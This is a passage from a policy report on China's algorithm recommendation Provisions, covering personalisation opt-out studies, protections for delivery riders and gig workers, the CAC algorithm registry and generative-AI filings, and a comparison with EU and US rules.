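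Gugushvili reports a similar effect on use in a two-week experiment with 612 TikTok users in the EU, whose Digital Services Act gives people a comparable choice. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. Both studies therefore support the off switch as a remedy for overuse, but neither gives much reason to expect it to reduce polarisation.

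Article 17 changes what people see only if they turn personalisation off. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) designed a trial of messages that might persuade them to do so. They planned to divide 1,200 Douyin users into three groups of 400. One group would read that turning personalisation off can curb overuse and, a week later, that it can broaden their sources of information. Another would read the same messages in reverse order, and the control group would read unrelated text of similar length. Participants would upload screenshots so the researchers could verify their settings. The trial could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points between groups. It was due to end in July 2025, but only the design is public. (A "pilot" registration with the same dates and numbers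 seems to describe the same study.) Neither the registered documents nor the reports on Douyin's new website and the CAC's results give the share of users who have already opted out. Without that figure, nobody can judge how far Article 17 has changed what people in general see.

### Riders and drivers

Meituan's changes came during and just after the campaign, more than four years after *Renwu* described riders trapped by its deadlines. By March 2025 the company had published the rules for its estimated delivery times, and for difficult orders, such as long trips, it gave a range of times instead of a single minute. It was also about to introduce a nationwide fatigue limit, under which the app would warn riders after eight hours of deliveries in a day and log them out after twelve. In April the company told Securities Times that it would phase out pay deductions for lateness by the end of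 the year and rely on rewards instead. Caixin Global reported in January that Ele.me was also taking measures against exhaustion.

The campaign was probably not the only cause. The timing also fits competition from JD.com, a retailer that had just entered food delivery and was paying riders' social insurance, which put pressure on Meituan to treat its own riders better. An analyst at a state research institute, identified by a pseudonym in Securities Times, cited this competition as one reason for the move from penalties to rewards.

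*“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (Workers' Daily, 2026) found that the fatigue limit was having a real effect a year after it was introduced. The newspaper, which belongs to the official trade union federation, interviewed Wan Denghui, a rider whom the app had forcibly logged out at the twelve-hour limit more than 200 times in little over a year. He said he was less tired now and had been harming his health by overworking because he needed the money. His case shows that the limit works but does little to change the reasons for long hours, since he was still often working twelve-hour days. Experts told the newspaper that hours alone are a crude measure of fatigue and that the mechanism should be more flexible, since some riders want to earn more.

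In *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhou report similar pressures among ride-hailing drivers, who also work under dispatch algorithms. The drivers they studied in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu practised *yanghao* ("nurturing the account"), working to keep up their standing with the algorithm, and their income became less closely tied to their effort. The study has no comparison from before 2022, so it does not show whether conditions have improved. It suggests, however, that four years after Article 20 took effect, the algorithm could still push drivers into extra work for uncertain reward.

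### Were Articles 20 and 21 too weak?

Other authorities have since acted on behalf of workers. On 30 October 2025, Shenzhen's legislature passed a decision on workers in new forms of employment that requires the city's internet regulators to supervise how platforms write their algorithm rules. In February 2026, the labour ministry and six other departments gave guidance to 16 companies, including Meituan and Didi, according to Xinhua's *China issues labor guidance for platform firms to protect workers' rights* (2026). In April, the Party and the State Council issued national guidelines urging platforms to set reasonable pay based on the work and its intensity, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026).

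The most detailed text is a 54-article draft, written by seven departments and released by the labour ministry on 8 October 2026. About 84 million people work in new forms of employment, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026). The draft would require platforms to design reasonable systems for allocating tasks and avoid targets or incentives that encourage overwork. A person would have to review any decision with major consequences for a worker, such as banning an account or cutting off orders. When workers challenge their pay, hours, ratings or a ban, the company would have 48 hours to investigate and reply, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban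 algorithmic discrimination and require platforms to explain to workers how the algorithms operate.

Article 20 depends on rights that other rules grant. Many riders had few of those rights because they take orders from a platform without meeting the legal test for employment. The draft would fill that gap by requiring platforms to sign written agreements on pay and labour protection with such workers, and full labour contracts with those who meet the test. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says the draft's biggest breakthrough is that it includes the first group.

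Article 20 was too weak to protect couriers by itself, but stricter wording from the CAC might not have helped much. Protecting couriers also required labour law, and the labour ministry was not among the four agencies that signed the Provisions. The article was still a first step, because it brought dispatch algorithms within the regulators' reach and gave the 2024 campaign a legal basis for its demands on behalf of couriers. The new draft addresses many of the same issues in more detail, but couriers waited more than four and a half years for it.

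The draft may share one of its predecessor's weaknesses, because it too would be a departmental rule, and it relies on existing legislation for penalties such as orders to pay missing wages. Analysts doubt how well it will work, citing financial pressure, the variety of working arrangements and the difficulty of enforcement, according to CNA's *No easy gig* (2026). Comments closed on 8 November 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. A draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law, released in July 2026, would require platforms to protect the lawful rights of workers as well as merchants. As a law, it would carry more weight than a departmental rule, but its wording is as general as Article 20's.

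Article 21, on prices, had a different defect, which was that it did not define "unreasonable". The campaign checklist supplied a partial test in 2024, and the trading-platform and pricing rules of 2026 went further, mostly building on Article 21 rather than replacing it. It is harder to tell whether loyal customers now pay less, because that would require comparing what different customers paid, and the campaign recorded what platforms had to display and explain.

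## What does the algorithm registry disclose, and how have the rules been judged abroad?

Article 24 of the Provisions created the algorithm registry, an online filing system run by the CAC. Chinese authorities keep many such lists, covering construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. Sheehan stresses that these lists are meant to inform the government and are explicitly not licences. The registry attracted little notice at first, but he now considers it the most consequential part of the Provisions.

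### How a filing works

A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capability". The Provisions do not define the phrase, which the CAC used in a 2018 regulation on security assessments. That regulation covers forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service that lets the public voice opinions or could move people to act together. Weibo plainly qualifies under that definition. Meituan and Ele.me both filed their delivery algorithms, although software that sends couriers to restaurants does not obviously qualify. The first batch of filings even included apps that recommend parenting tips. In its filing guide, the Guangzhou city government tells every company that uses algorithmic recommendation to file, which is more than Article 24 requires.

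A company that launches a short-video app has ten working days from the launch to file. It first enters details about itself on the registry's website, and officials must approve these before it can enter the algorithm and the product that uses it. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text the company proposes to publish.

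The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. It must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or refuse an incomplete one and explain why. Article 25, in DigiChina's translation, gives no other ground for refusal, so formally officials check only whether the filing is complete, not whether the algorithm is safe. The article does not require the app to go offline during the review. Once the filing is accepted, the company must display its number prominently in the app, with a link to the published entry. A company that used false materials to obtain its filing loses it, and in serious cases also faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

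### What the public sees and what the CAC sees

The CAC published the first 30 filings on 12 August 2022, with the stated aim of giving users more insight, according to Table.Media's *Tech giants disclose algorithms* (2022). The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives each algorithm's name, type, owner, product, main use and filing number. The entry for the search engine 360 describes an algorithm that takes the words a user types and finds matching web pages. A separate page for each algorithm usually adds short answers under six headings, such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism".

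These answers can reveal very little. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote Weibo's description of its hot-search list, which amounts to this formula:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

They object that an outsider could have guessed as much. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, and it has no term for manual intervention, such as Weibo's scheme for "positive energy" topics. Someone who knows the formula therefore still can't tell why a topic ranks first.

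Meituan's filing is more specific. According to Sheehan, the company wrote that its algorithm produces four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The claim concerns the delivery deadlines that *Renwu* exposed, but couriers cannot check it from the registry page.

The CAC receives much more than it publishes, as Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the algorithm, give the source of the data, and declare whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. They also upload the security self-assessment. Its required contents are not public, but Sheehan thinks the reports probably follow the CAC's 2018 document on security assessments. The manual shows only the titles of two further sections, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on risk prevention. Sheehan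 attributes the secrecy to concern for trade secrets.

Sheehan and Du concluded from the manual and later reporting that a filing does not give the government a company's source code or direct access to its algorithm. Some observers took the filing duty to mean that companies were handing over their code, and early press reports left room for this belief. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) noted that the public list contained no code, but that it was unclear how much of their software the companies had revealed to the government. *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022) ran under a headline about Beijing exposing "closely guarded details". The same week, however, Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) reported that the CAC required only basic information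 for now. Officials might still get a closer look during an inspection, because Article 28 obliges companies to provide the "necessary" technical and data support.

### Where the idea came from

Sheehan traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. A student had died after bogus medical treatment that he found through a Baidu advertisement. At a forum on the scandal, Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms publicly.

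The other possible source is New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies, which the mayor had created by executive order. One of the experts the CAC consulted on the Provisions pointed to the directory, which was new at the time. One entry describes a "growth model" for assessing teachers, which compares pupils' results with predictions based on earlier achievement, disability and economic disadvantage. China's public pages contain similar descriptions. However, New York's directory helps citizens oversee their government, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state more information than it gives citizens.

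Sheehan does not choose between the two, and the evidence for each is thin: Liu spoke early, and one adviser mentioned New York. The CAC had already set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019, so it needed neither of them to think of a registry. The public description of how each product works was new, and either could have suggested it.

### The extension to synthetic media and generative AI

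Later rules reused the registry by referring back to the Provisions. Regulations on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-edited media such as deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. Their Article 19 extends the filing procedure to providers of such services and to "technical supporters", which supply the technology to others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its public app and website and once for products it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In July 2023, the interim measures on generative AI also required providers to file under the Provisions.

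Regulators then added a second, more demanding procedure for public-facing generative AI, and the CAC publishes the results separately. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 748 for the end of 2025. Another 955 apps and features that use an already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local offices.

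ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* distinguishes three sets of records in the registry, covering non-generative technology such as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, and generative AI. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counts 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies as of April 2025, with 250 to 300 added each month. State-affiliated bodies had registered about 22 percent of the generative tools and foreign companies 0.5 percent, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. These figures cover only generative tools and exclude recommendation algorithms, the registry's original subject. The duty to file recommendation algorithms remains in force, as the law firm Han Kun confirms in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

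### Record or licence?

Sheehan argues that after generative AI took off in 2023, regulators began to treat filing "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The Guangzhou guide supports his view. A company filing a large model must give officials test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off. The provincial office tests the model, and the CAC then conducts its own technical review. A company that fails at the provincial stage must revise its documents or model and resubmit. According to Sheehan, a draft standard of October 2023 proposed that less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable and that over 90 percent of answers to sensitive prompts must be acceptable. The press also often describes filing as approval, as in Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*,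 although deep synthesis algorithms go through the ordinary filing procedure.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang takes the opposite view, citing lawyers' observations, in a passage that Bit Wise quotes, that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. The text of the Provisions supports her view, since a deadline ten days after launch makes little sense for a licence. Apps that call on a filed model also have an easier route, and the Guangzhou guide exempts them from submitting a security assessment report. Officials have promised to make filing cheaper and quicker. In Beijing the average time for a large model had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still longer than the 30 working days that Article 25 allows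 for an ordinary filing.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two filing procedures as one. Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that the original algorithm filing was largely a formality, while large-model filing involved repeated testing before launch, mainly of content control. Zhang's description therefore fits recommendation algorithms and many apps built on other companies' models, while Sheehan's fits public chatbots and image generators. However, the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted, and the procedure kept changing.

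Nobody outside the government knows how often models get stuck in the filing process, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models and found that only about 45 percent had filed, but research institutes had built 60 of them and may never have meant to release them. Apple's case suggests that the wait can be long. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce its filing until July 2026 (张, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). Apple also had to find a Chinese partner, so the CAC may not have caused all of the delay.

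### Judgements from abroad

Sheehan and Du come close to calling the registry a censorship tool. They write that it reinforces the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as security and risk. They also compare it to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy and were called futile by many people until the government learned enough to tighten control. Sheehan agrees that the central goal was to control what algorithms promote, but he points to the clause on couriers, which had a different origin. The clause is good evidence that the Provisions do more than censor, but it doesn't answer the charge that Articles 6 and 11 extend censorship.

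A related criticism is that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the state. Sheehan accepts this description and reports that many foreign observers see a contradiction that defeats a core purpose of regulating technology. He replies that this is "simply the reality" in China, and that the protection from companies is still meaningful. The Provisions place one limit on officials, who must keep confidential any personal information and trade secrets they learn during inspections. The PIPL also applies to state bodies, but lets them handle data without telling people if notice would impede their official duties. Laws on platforms do not normally restrain governments, and the EU's does not. Unlike people in China, however, Europeans can challenge their governments' use of data in independent courts.

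Sheehan and Du are more positive about the registry as an experiment. Every government will have to find out whether regulators can gain real insight into algorithms, and China was among the first to try. They compare the filings to model cards, short documents in which AI developers describe a model's data, uses and limitations. Model cards often compare performance across demographic groups, whereas the registry emphasises security, and citizens are not invited to look for bias. In the United States, Meta and Alphabet had successfully argued that their algorithms were trade secrets, according to Lokmat Times' *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to govt* (2022). The registry may show other governments that companies can publish descriptions of their algorithms without giving up their code, though the Weibo example suggests that regulators would have to demand better descriptions.

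Officials may also lack the expertise to use what they collect. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of the technology that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. Sheehan and Du argue that regulators have to start somewhere, and that even a sparse record shows them where to ask for more information. By 2024 Sheehan thought that both the registry and its regulators had evolved. Some lawyers also told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its tests to specialist agencies, which would provide some of the missing expertise. That progress concerns generative AI, however. None of these sources describes a case in which officials used a filing to find a fault in a recommendation algorithm.

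### Comparison with EU and US law

Sheehan and Du call the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, the most direct parallel to the registry. The United States has no general federal law on feeds, but the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill that Senator John Thune first introduced in 2019, would give users a similar choice.

| Subject | Provisions | DSA | Filter Bubble bill |
|---|---|---|---|
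| Who must offer a feed without profiling | Providers of any size | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Large platforms |
| What users get | A non-personalised option or an off switch | At least one option not based on profiling | A version that uses only data they expressly supplied for that purpose |
| What platforms explain | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | That the feed relies on user-specific data |
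| Outside checks | Filing and state inspection | For the largest platforms, yearly independent audits and data access for regulators and approved researchers | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |

The Chinese right to a feed without profiling covers more companies than the European one, but the European transparency rules require more explanation. Weibo's formula would only partly satisfy the DSA, which would also require the company to explain why some factors count for more than others. Platforms that demote a post must also tell the user and give a reason under the DSA, as Friedmann wanted for Chinese uploaders. The DSA's maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 100,000 yuan under the Provisions themselves. Neither the DSA nor Thune's bill requires platforms to promote particular values, so European and American users who leave the personalised feed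 do not get a front page partly shaped by the state.

The US Senate passed a version of Thune's bill in July 2024 as part of a child-safety package, but the House did not vote on it in that Congress. New York State went further that year with a law that requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor what it calls an "addictive feed".

The dates make it very unlikely that the EU or Thune took the opt-out from China. The European Commission proposed an option without profiling in December 2020, eight months before the CAC published its draft, and Thune's bill is older still. Sheehan, writing alone and with Du, names no foreign law that borrowed from the Provisions, but that work was about how China makes its rules, not who copies them. Sheehan does document influence on China, where scholars and regulators closely followed American and European debates while the CAC was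 writing its rules.
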